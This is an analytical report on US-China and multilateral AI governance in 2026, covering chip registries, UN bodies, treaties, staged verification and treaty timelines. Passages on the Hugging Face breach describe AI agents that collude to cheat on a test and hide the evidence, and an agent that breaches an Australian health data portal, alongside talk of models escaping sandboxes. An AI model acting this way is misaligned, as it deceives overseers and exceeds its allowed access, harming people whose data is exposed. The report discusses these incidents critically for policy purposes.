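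The rule also creates several parts of a chip registry:

- Chip factories and packaging companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless an approved or authorised company designed them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
- Suppliers have to find out who owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre won't tell them, the government presumes that they know of a forbidden use.
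- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence. Companies with American headquarters are exempt but must report every month, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes.

This is useful technical preparation for a treaty, but it may do more diplomatic harm than good, because one side can use the same records to restrict the other. Suppose a treaty required China to declare every large cluster that its companies use, including rented ones. A Chinese company that declared 2,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre would be giving the US Commerce Department evidence for cutting off the company's chip supply. China would be foolish to agree unless the treaty barred that use of the information and China believed the United States would comply.

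The department released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on the day he was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action over technology before such meetings. This may be effective bargaining, but if controls tighten before a summit and officials delay enforcing them to protect a truce, Beijing has little reason to think that a promise about chips would survive the next dispute.

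Americans have their own reasons for distrust, and any official who remembers how many chips smugglers have brought into China will doubt a Chinese declaration. But the smuggling is much stronger evidence that chips can be hidden than that China would break a treaty it had signed, because smuggling breaks American law rather than a promise China has made.

Relaxing the chip controls is also the most valuable thing the United States could offer China in return for inspections. Doing so early would give up that leverage and increase the number of chips to be checked, but if the controls stayed in place whatever China did, it would gain no chips by admitting inspectors. The United States could avoid both problems by promising China more chips for each stage of verification that works, though the bills in Congress would make it harder for a president to keep that promise.

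### The two positions, measure by measure

In the table, "accepted" means a government supports some version of the measure with other states. "Contested" means its officials disagree, or it has rejected one version without clearly ruling out others. "Refused" means its public statements rule out the measure for now.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | **Accepted.** It announced the incident line with China, and its task force says developers must report security incidents. | **Accepted.** Xi agreed to the line, and Liu wants a shared definition of an incident. |
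| Testing standards | **Contested.** The accord leaves standards to the companies, government reviews follow a confidential framework, and Britain lost and regained early access within weeks. | **Accepted** in principle. Ma called for common standards, and domestic rules use state-backed standards and outside testing. He did not offer foreign testers early access. |
| Chip registry | **Contested.** The November rule and the chip-tracking bill would follow exported chips, but they would not give China data about American ones. | **Contested.** China opposes the American controls. A registry that counted both countries' chips would be a different proposal. |
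| Inspection | **Refused** for international bodies. Kratsios rejected centralised control, and the accord relies on auditors who work with the companies. | **Contested.** China has not proposed monitors inside companies, and Liu would keep core technology and weights private, but neither position excludes every kind of inspection. |
| Training cap | **Refused.** Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle SI". | **Refused** in September 2026, when the proposal came with chip restrictions. Liu's question about when to stop training suggests that a conditional pause is open to discussion. |

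## Bringing in the rest of the world

An agreement between the United States and China would leave out the other 191 UN members. Some of those states make chipmaking machines or host data centres, and many buy the leading developers' products. They already belong to several international AI bodies, but at the end of 2026 none of these bodies could inspect a data centre or stop a training run.

### The UN panel and dialogue

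The UN General Assembly created both of the UN's new AI bodies in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research and publishes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus briefs on particular subjects. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and its work covers only non-military AI. UN staff support the panel but do not review its findings.

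The United States let that resolution pass by consensus, then demanded a vote on the panel's members in February 2026. It lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, said that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence (AP, 2026). The objection is odd because this panel cannot give orders to governments or demand data from companies.

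The panel's first brief, published in September 2026, examined the Hugging Face breach. In passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel distinguishes two kinds of failure. Making a system more capable usually helps when it fails for lack of skill, but can make the problem worse when an agent skilfully pursues a goal its users don't want, because the agent gets better at finding loopholes. The panel puts the breach in the second group because the agents worked together to cheat on a test and hide the evidence.

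The experts also found failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and response. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. This is a better argument for an international incident registry than the breach alone. The panel based its account on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, so it could not examine anything OpenAI chose not to share. It reviewed practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power but made no recommendations.

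Critics think the panel pays too little attention to the people who build AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's July report leaves developers out of its definition of AI, even though it attributes most harm to design and deployment decisions. The criticism applies less to the September brief, which describes poor network isolation and slow monitoring, both plainly a company's failures.

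The other UN body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum where governments, companies and other groups discuss policy. The UN scheduled its first session for Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI agents evolve, UN panel calls for stronger safety measures*. The Dialogue is meant to build consensus and cannot bind anyone.

### A treaty, a network and two rival groups

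The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU all signed. But the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and by September 2026 only the EU had ratified it (Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026)).

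A state that has signed but not ratified the treaty only has to avoid defeating its purpose. Even in force, the treaty would have no inspectors. Its Conference of the Parties could interpret the text and monitor how members apply it, but could not punish them. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but not national defence. A government could therefore train a model of any size without breaching the treaty.

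The network of national AI safety institutes has a weaker legal basis but more technical skill. Ten countries and the EU set out the plan in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). According to a UK government announcement, the institutes were to share information about models' abilities and risks and monitor safety incidents. A statement of intent gives an institute no right to test another country's models, so the White House was able to interrupt Britain's early access.

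China and the United States have each formed their own group, according to an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members. It has since grown to 37, mostly developing countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia. Its slogan is "AI for All", and it aims to keep Western companies from monopolising the technology. Nothing in the editorial suggests that WAICO could inspect a Chinese laboratory.

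Pax Silica, the American-led group, had 26 signatories by November 2026. Its non-binding declaration is about securing the AI supply chain and reducing dependence on China, so it sets no limit on what members build. The Standard compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but rightly qualifies the comparison. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Australia and Singapore were discussing AI cooperation with Chinese leaders days after signing a new Pax Silica declaration in November.

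### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the most ambitious multilateral proposal on 21 September 2026. The text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, contains three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These would include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
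2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Countries in every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Press counts of the signatories differ. The Finnish list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Countries that did not sign include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India,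 according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

The convening role is the newest part of the proposal. Governments would have to meet if a model passed an agreed test of, for example, its ability to carry out cyberattacks. This would be useful even without penalties, because governments could not easily claim that they hadn't known what the model could do. But the leaders set no thresholds and did not say what the meeting could decide. American or Chinese developers would also have to give testers access.

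AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, doubts that a new institution should come first. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years, and that the EU and the United States could already use existing laws to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. He is right that governments needn't wait, but they could use existing laws and still work towards a new institution. EU law also does not apply to a model that a developer never offers in Europe.

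### What the General Assembly did next

Two months later, the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI but did not take up the proposed institution. The draft supports the existing panel and dialogue and confirms the UN's central role in discussing AI. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) adds that the draft opposes a monopoly by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored the draft. The full Assembly was due to vote in December, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

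The committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions. India, Brazil and China voted in favour, according to 72news's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said Western states had objected mainly to the passages on sharing technology, and accused them of using pretexts to delay decisions. That is only Russia's account, and some governments may have objected to Russia's sponsorship as much as to the text, since 117 states had supported the panel itself in February.

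Russia's position is narrower than its talk of a "technology for all" suggests, since its ambassador to the UN has said he sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI. Russia is also well behind the leaders in commercial AI, so it gives up little by demanding that they share it.

The positions of Britain and France are less clear, because both want international rules but neither appeared on the September list. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he hoped to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Russia, so it is a better forum than the Call for seeking their consent. Britain may also be wary of joining a campaign that Washington dislikes, because it relies on American goodwill for access to models.

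After pressing for stronger controls on AI at the UN in September, French President Emmanuel Macron turned first to the companies. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed his Paris Call for AI Safety and promised to build shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the agreement had no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). A working shutdown mechanism would be valuable, but because the pledge is voluntary, each company decides when to use its own.

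### What middle powers control

Middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China with real diplomatic, economic or supply-chain weight, have five main sources of leverage.

| Leverage | Who has it | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | The EU and other large markets | Make developers accept testing and report incidents | Does not reach military projects or models that developers keep to themselves |
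| Chipmaking equipment | The Netherlands and Japan | Slow the building of new chip factories | Existing chips keep working |
| Minerals | Australia, Kazakhstan and other mining countries | Make chips more expensive | China does most of the refining |
| Data-centre sites | The United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and others | Require inspections of the hardware they host | Most AI hardware is in the United States and China |
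| Expertise | Britain, Singapore and others | Supply testers and inspectors | Developers have to let them in |

Mining countries would have limited leverage from withholding minerals. The Standard cites International Energy Agency data showing that China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%. A mining country that withheld ore would mostly deprive Chinese refineries, and it would give Beijing a reason to retaliate by withholding refined metals.

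Host countries' leverage is also limited by where the world's computing power is located. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries. If those other countries closed their data centres to uninspected training, American companies could probably move most of the work to the United States, though they would need more electricity there.

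ASML's chipmaking machines give the Netherlands the most powerful single source of leverage. But the machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate by cutting off the supply of those parts. A Dutch government that withheld the machines would be taking that risk to slow factories whose output might matter two or three years later.

Expertise is the easiest contribution to make. Singapore's AI Safety Institute already develops tests and common practices, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Singapore also works with both American and Chinese AI, so Chinese officials might accept a Singaporean inspector where they would refuse an American, and American officials might prefer a Singaporean inspector to a Chinese one. This would help only if both powers already wanted a treaty.

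### Could a coalition compel anyone?

A company facing a condition on sales will compare the cost of meeting it with the sales it would otherwise lose. Let *R* be the company's yearly revenue, *s* the share that comes from the coalition's members, and *c* the yearly cost of complying. Leaving aside reputation and future growth, the company complies if:

***c* < *s* × *R***

If a developer earns $50 billion a year, a quarter of it in the coalition, refusing independent tests would cost it $12.5 billion, so it should accept tests that cost $500 million. The EU already uses this kind of power. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP if they offer those models in Europe, wherever they trained them.

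A demand to stop frontier training is different because, if the developer stopped and its rivals did not, it could eventually lose the $37.5 billion in revenue it gets from the rest of the world. In that extreme case, it would comply only if the coalition provided more than half of its revenue. Applying the ban to every developer would solve part of the problem, since rivals that kept training would also lose the coalition's market. But each developer would still be tempted to give up that market and try to win customers everywhere else.

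These calculations also assume that the company is free to choose. The US government could tell it not to comply, or could retaliate with tariffs. As with the import bans proposed by Trager and colleagues, the coalition's own hospitals and banks would lose American models they depend on, and would quickly complain to their governments.

Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, wants each country to act without waiting for a treaty. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) proposes licensing, liability for companies, criminal liability for executives, and barring companies that fail basic safety requirements from the market. Countries such as Kenya or Spain could pass these laws. He also asks every country to halt the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself, but most governments could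 only ban it in advance because nobody is doing it on their territory.

A middle-power coalition that included the EU and stayed united could therefore probably compel commercial developers to accept tests and report incidents. It would have to rely on persuasion to get the United States and China to limit training, a much larger concession than letting Britain test American models again.

### Exclusion and denied technology

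Developing countries have repeatedly asked for a say in the rules. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, told the General Assembly in 2025 that the new bodies needed "full inclusion of developing countries" and help with building capacity, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Separate rules made by two powers would not give developing countries that inclusion or help.

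*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, develops this objection. After their September summit, the United States and China planned a channel for reporting AI incidents but did not publicly define "incident". Their definition could become the rule for everyone, though no other country helped write it. The commentary urges India to influence the definitions of "incident" and "capability threshold" now, while the two countries are still competing for its market.

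India has avoided committing itself to one course. It belongs to Pax Silica but did not join WAICO or sign the Call. It has argued that governance must not make the gap in capability between countries permanent. India has never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory for letting five states keep their weapons.

A training cap that applied equally to everyone would be fairer than that treaty, but it could still preserve existing inequalities. MIRI's limit would rule out training runs costing little more than a million dollars, which an Indian university might be able to afford. American and Chinese companies would also have to stop runs above the limit, but they could keep using the much larger models they had already trained. A government that believes superintelligence could kill everybody may accept this for the sake of safety, but one that mainly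 worries about poverty has little reason to.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the best case against denying other countries AI technology. Countries that cannot train large models can download open-weight ones and adapt them to local needs. If richer states restrict these models without offering an alternative, he expects users to turn to smuggled hardware, unmonitored local copies or foreign cloud services with less oversight. Regulators would then know less about how people use AI.

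That is persuasive for models already in circulation. It is weaker for a future model with dangerous abilities, because safeguards can be easy to remove. Researchers Gomes cites removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to a closed model through its developer's paid service, so closed models aren't safe either, but a developer can shut down a customer's account. Gomes would rely on chips that enforce safety rules, overseen by a body somewhat like the IAEA. Those chips need years of development, so for now his compromise leaves governments with the choice he wants to avoid.

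A treaty could meet part of the objection by guaranteeing poorer members supervised access to AI, including time on monitored data centres and the use of approved models. The promise would need a budget and a delivery date. Without them, developing countries would be giving up a right they could use today for a benefit that richer members might never provide.

### Many members or strong rules

Every extra state that has to agree makes a strict rule harder to adopt. If each state were independently 90% likely to accept it, the chance of two states both accepting would be 81%, but the chance of all 20 countries behind the Call accepting would be only 12%. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative. Majority voting would be quicker, but in the General Assembly it produces resolutions that the losing side can ignore.

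A training limit can work without all 193 UN member states. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud data centres offering AI chips in only 30 countries. Some other countries have private clusters, and companies could build in a country that stayed outside the agreement, so more countries would have to join. But an agreement among the United States, China and a few dozen chipmaking and hosting states could cover nearly all large-scale training.

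The UN panel and a registry can be open to all states from the start, because each new member adds evidence and incident reports and gives up little by sharing them. The same membership should not control inspections, because a state with no data centres could trade its vote for something unrelated.

The states left out of those decisions would still be affected by them. A small founding group could give regional blocs elected seats on its governing council. Those members would vote on the definitions and on access to approved models, but would have no say over urgent inspections. This would slow some decisions, but without it India could reasonably see the agreement as another treaty that lets the leading states keep what they have.

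## Building an agreement in stages

The American and Chinese governments have already reached a few understandings about AI. All are weak, and the contents of some are unclear because officials have announced more than their governments have written down.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting, but the leaders signed nothing and created no way to verify compliance. American and Chinese officials had held one round of talks on AI in Geneva that May, and no second round followed while Biden was president.

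The subject came up again after Trump visited China in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two governments would hold talks on AI. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

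After Xi's visit to Washington, each government published a text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The texts are almost identical, and each announces a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text gives the date as "in November 2026". *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), in The Korea Times, reports that the White House also claimed the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text still calls it AI.

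Xi and Trump may have wanted different things from the dialogue. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Chinese account in which Xi wants to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI and Trump favours more cooperation. Hours before the meeting, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too.

The gap between what officials said and what was put in writing widened after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). The American broadcaster VOA notes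 that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Written | Written |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Written | Written, in nearly the same words |
| Human involvement in major military action, November 2026 | Oral, from Bessent | Written, but says only that AI must stay under human control |
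| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Oral, from Trump | Written, but promises only more communication and cooperation |

The Chinese entries for November come from the official account, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent's version is plausible, since Xi had accepted the nuclear rule two years earlier. But China hasn't published that version, so nobody can hold China to it.

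Even Bessent's version leaves open the main question of how the rule would work. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval is enough, software could then choose several hundred targets and a human would still have been "involved".

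As of early December 2026, the leaders' next chance to put any of this in writing was the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. It would be their fourth meeting since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*.

A quick result on AI would be surprising. China revealed after the September visit that the two countries' armed forces were working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. They were still working on it in November, slowed by differing views within the American administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Military accidents are a much more familiar subject than AI, since the two countries have had a formal agreement to discuss safety at sea since 1998.

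### What an incident channel still needs

The September texts don't define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody knows what each side would have to tell the other.

Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

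The Hugging Face breach would probably count under Triolo's definition, but not under Chan's, because the agents obtained only limited private data. Australia has since said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there. That incident crossed a border, but it would fall outside Triolo's trigger because Australia is neither of the two countries.

A 1986 nuclear convention offers a better definition. It requires a state to notify others of an accident that has released radioactive material, or probably will, if the material could cross a border and affect another state's safety. An AI version could apply when a model has escaped its test environment, or probably will, and could harm people or systems in another country. This definition would include near misses and would also cover Australia.

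The two governments also need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they use the channel. If the threshold is low, officials will spend their time on trivial break-ins and reveal a lot about their weak points to a rival, but if it is high, they will seldom use the channel and may not trust it when they need it. They could avoid both problems by exchanging a regular written summary of smaller incidents and keeping urgent calls for serious ones. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

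Triolo thinks China and the United States need domestic reporting rules first, because a government can't pass on what its companies haven't reported. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, within an hour if they run critical infrastructure. But a model's escape from a sandbox might not count as one if it doesn't damage anyone's network. The United States still needs a legal penalty to back the White House task force's demand for reports.

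The channel will also need technical staff who can tell a dangerous escape from a routine bug, and who know their counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, even though the phone line was working. Kelly and colleagues rightly call for a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. The operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline keep up such a habit by exchanging test messages every hour.

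### From talking to limits

MIRI thinks states could reach its treaty by starting with transparency, then moving to confidence-building, verification, and finally limits. The measures and conditions below illustrate how that could work.

| Stage | Possible measures | What would have to be true before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Incident reports, published safety rules, a list of large data centres | Each state's declarations match what the other already knows from its own intelligence |
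| Confidence-building | Shared test methods, visits, trial inspections at one site each | Inspectors catch violations planted for the exercise, and no secrets leak |
| Verification | Chip registration, permanent monitoring of declared sites, challenge inspections | The compute that nobody can account for is too small for a dangerous run |
| Limits | A cap on training, with penalties | Both governments fear unrestrained AI more than they value winning |

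The dialogue and the incident channel belong to the first stage. Bessent tried to start the second stage. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether they did so in Shenzhen.

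This order has the same drawback for China that the Baruch Plan had for the Soviet Union, because China would have to reveal its chips before any American company stopped training. Each stage would therefore have to bring China something in return, such as access to more American chips.

The last condition in the table also differs in kind from the others. Engineers can show that a monitoring system works, but that doesn't make a president afraid of superintelligence. The plan could therefore succeed technically and still stop before governments agree to limits. The world would still be better prepared, because governments that later became frightened could impose a limit within weeks instead of first spending years counting chips.

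Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be near the most the current US-China relationship allows. He gives a good reason: the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

If each of the four stages took two years and algorithms improved threefold a year, a compute limit fixed at the start would be in effect about 6,600 times looser by the end. The stages should therefore overlap. For example, registration of new chips at the factory could begin while diplomats are still negotiating what counts as an incident.

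### Which legal form to use

An American president can commit the country in four main ways.

| Route | Who has to approve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Chemical Weapons Convention, approved 74 to 26 in 1997 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in both houses | The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms with the Soviet Union |
| Executive agreement | The president alone, within existing powers | The 1963 hotline |
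| Political commitment | The president alone, and it isn't legally binding | The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran |

The president could create an incident channel by either of the last two routes. A training cap would be much harder. A president's signature on an international agreement can't by itself make it a crime for a private company to train a model, so Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law whichever route the president chose. A 1961 statute also requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American armaments "in a militarily significant manner", and opponents of a cap would surely argue that the statute applies to AI.

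If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. The 2026 midterm elections may have made the Senate slightly more likely to approve limits on AI, since the Republicans lost ground and some Democrats want far-reaching limits. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a ban on superintelligence. But an analyst quoted in The Straits Times expects Democrats in the new Congress to push for stricter chip controls on China, which would make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach.

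A treaty lasts longer than a political commitment, but not by as much as its legal status suggests. Trump left the Iran deal, a political commitment, in 2018, and he left the INF Treaty in 2019 even though the Senate had approved it. China can also leave a commitment incomplete. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has never ratified it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, Russia and China. The chemical weapons treaty needed ratification by any 65 states, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 others. An AI treaty could take effect as soon as the United States and China had ratified it, so that no third country could delay it, and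 other states could join later.

The test-ban treaty's signatories were right to set up a preparatory organisation without waiting for the treaty to take effect. The organisation now runs more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, and its network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, but it can't carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force. An AI treaty could create a similar body on the day of signature, to register chips and train inspectors while legislatures debate ratification.

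### How long treaties take

Arms-control talks have usually been slow, and ratification has sometimes added years.

| Agreement | From first talks or draft to entry into force | From signature to entry into force | How much looser a fixed compute limit would get after signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | 5 years | 2 months | 1.2 times |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 4.5 years | 20 months | 6 times |
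| INF Treaty | 7.5 years | 6 months | 1.7 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 17 years | 4.3 years | 110 times |

The last column again assumes threefold progress a year. A slow ratification therefore strengthens the case for a limit that falls automatically.

Whether these schedules are too slow depends on whose forecast of AI is right. Talks that began in January 2027 would produce a treaty in force by mid-2031 at the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2044 at the pace of the chemical weapons treaty. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that MIRI cites, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. On that forecast, even the slower pace might be acceptable to somebody willing to take a large risk. But AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, and if Amodei's warning about the next six to twelve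 months is correct, even the fastest treaty on the list took too long to serve as a model.

A bilateral agreement could be faster to negotiate, since most of the chemical weapons talks involved dozens of states. The final negotiations on the 1963 test ban took less than two weeks because the governments dropped the hardest issue, a ban on underground tests, for which the Americans had wanted on-site inspections. An AI agreement could probably be just as quick if it left out inspections too, but then it couldn't enforce a cap.

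### What the public wants

Polls find that Americans favour caution about AI, but the wording of the question makes a difference.

- In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.
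- In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. 64% thought that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.
- In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on certain kinds of AI research, and mentioned that experts disagreed. Support fell to a bare majority of 51%, with 25% opposed.

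The Rethink Priorities result is probably the best guide to a real campaign, where voters would hear from both sides. All three polls predate the Hugging Face breach, so support may have grown since. The polls don't measure whether Americans would accept Chinese inspectors in Texas, which is much harder to support than AI safety in general. In the Gallup survey, most people also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

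Public opinion matters most when people vote on it. In the 2026 midterms, voters in both parties opposed unrestrained data-centre growth, according to KJZZ. Much of their anger was about environmental damage and noise, so a politician could satisfy those voters by moving the buildings elsewhere.

### Waiting for a disaster

Some people think it will take a disaster to persuade states to accept oversight. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that deadly mistakes by military AI would continue until a catastrophic one "forces everyone to reconsider".

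History gives this view some support. The Washington–Moscow hotline and the partial test ban followed within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 led to the notification convention and a second convention on emergency assistance only five months later.

In both cases, though, much of the work had already been done. Governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before Chernobyl. The measures also required fairly little of states. States didn't adopt a general convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, without compulsory inspections.

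Other disasters produced much less. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not lead states to adopt the Baruch Plan. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, governments agreed on a safety convention within two years, but the First World War kept it from taking effect. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but the World Health Organization's members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025. By then the United States had left the talks, and the members had postponed a central part, on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens.

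A frightened government may also choose a bad measure. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and officials later relied on it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans.

The events of 2026 fit this mixed record. The Hugging Face breach can't have led to the US–China dialogue, which the two governments had agreed to in May, two months earlier, but it may well have helped produce the incident channel. When Trump announced the joint guardrails, he was under pressure from growing technology outages that had already led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He had rejected such controls at the APEC summit a day earlier, so the pressure may not have changed his mind for long.

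An AI disaster might also set the two countries against each other. If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, Congress would probably impose sanctions before considering a treaty, particularly if nobody could tell whether the attack was an accident. If the danger is superintelligence, there may be no useful warning, because the first disaster large enough to persuade both governments might leave nobody alive to negotiate. It would be sensible to draft a treaty and train inspectors in advance, so that governments could use a smaller disaster to reach an agreement.

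### When a small step replaces a larger one

The partial test ban shows how a modest agreement can weaken public pressure for a stronger one. It ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, which had spread radioactive fallout and frightened the public. The three countries moved their tests underground, the public lost interest, and the United States carried out more than twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. Governments took another 33 years to agree on a full ban.

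An incident channel could have the same effect. Leaders could point to it whenever somebody asked for limits, while the companies carried on as before. The joint guardrails are even easier to use this way because they have no text to criticize as inadequate.

A weak agreement sometimes grows stronger, and refusing small steps wouldn't necessarily bring larger ones closer. In March 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that required little more than research and cooperation. Two and a half years later they added the Montreal Protocol, with binding limits. The climate convention of 1992 started in a similar way, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60%. The ozone negotiators had an easier problem, but when they adopted the convention they had also agreed to keep working on a protocol with actual controls.

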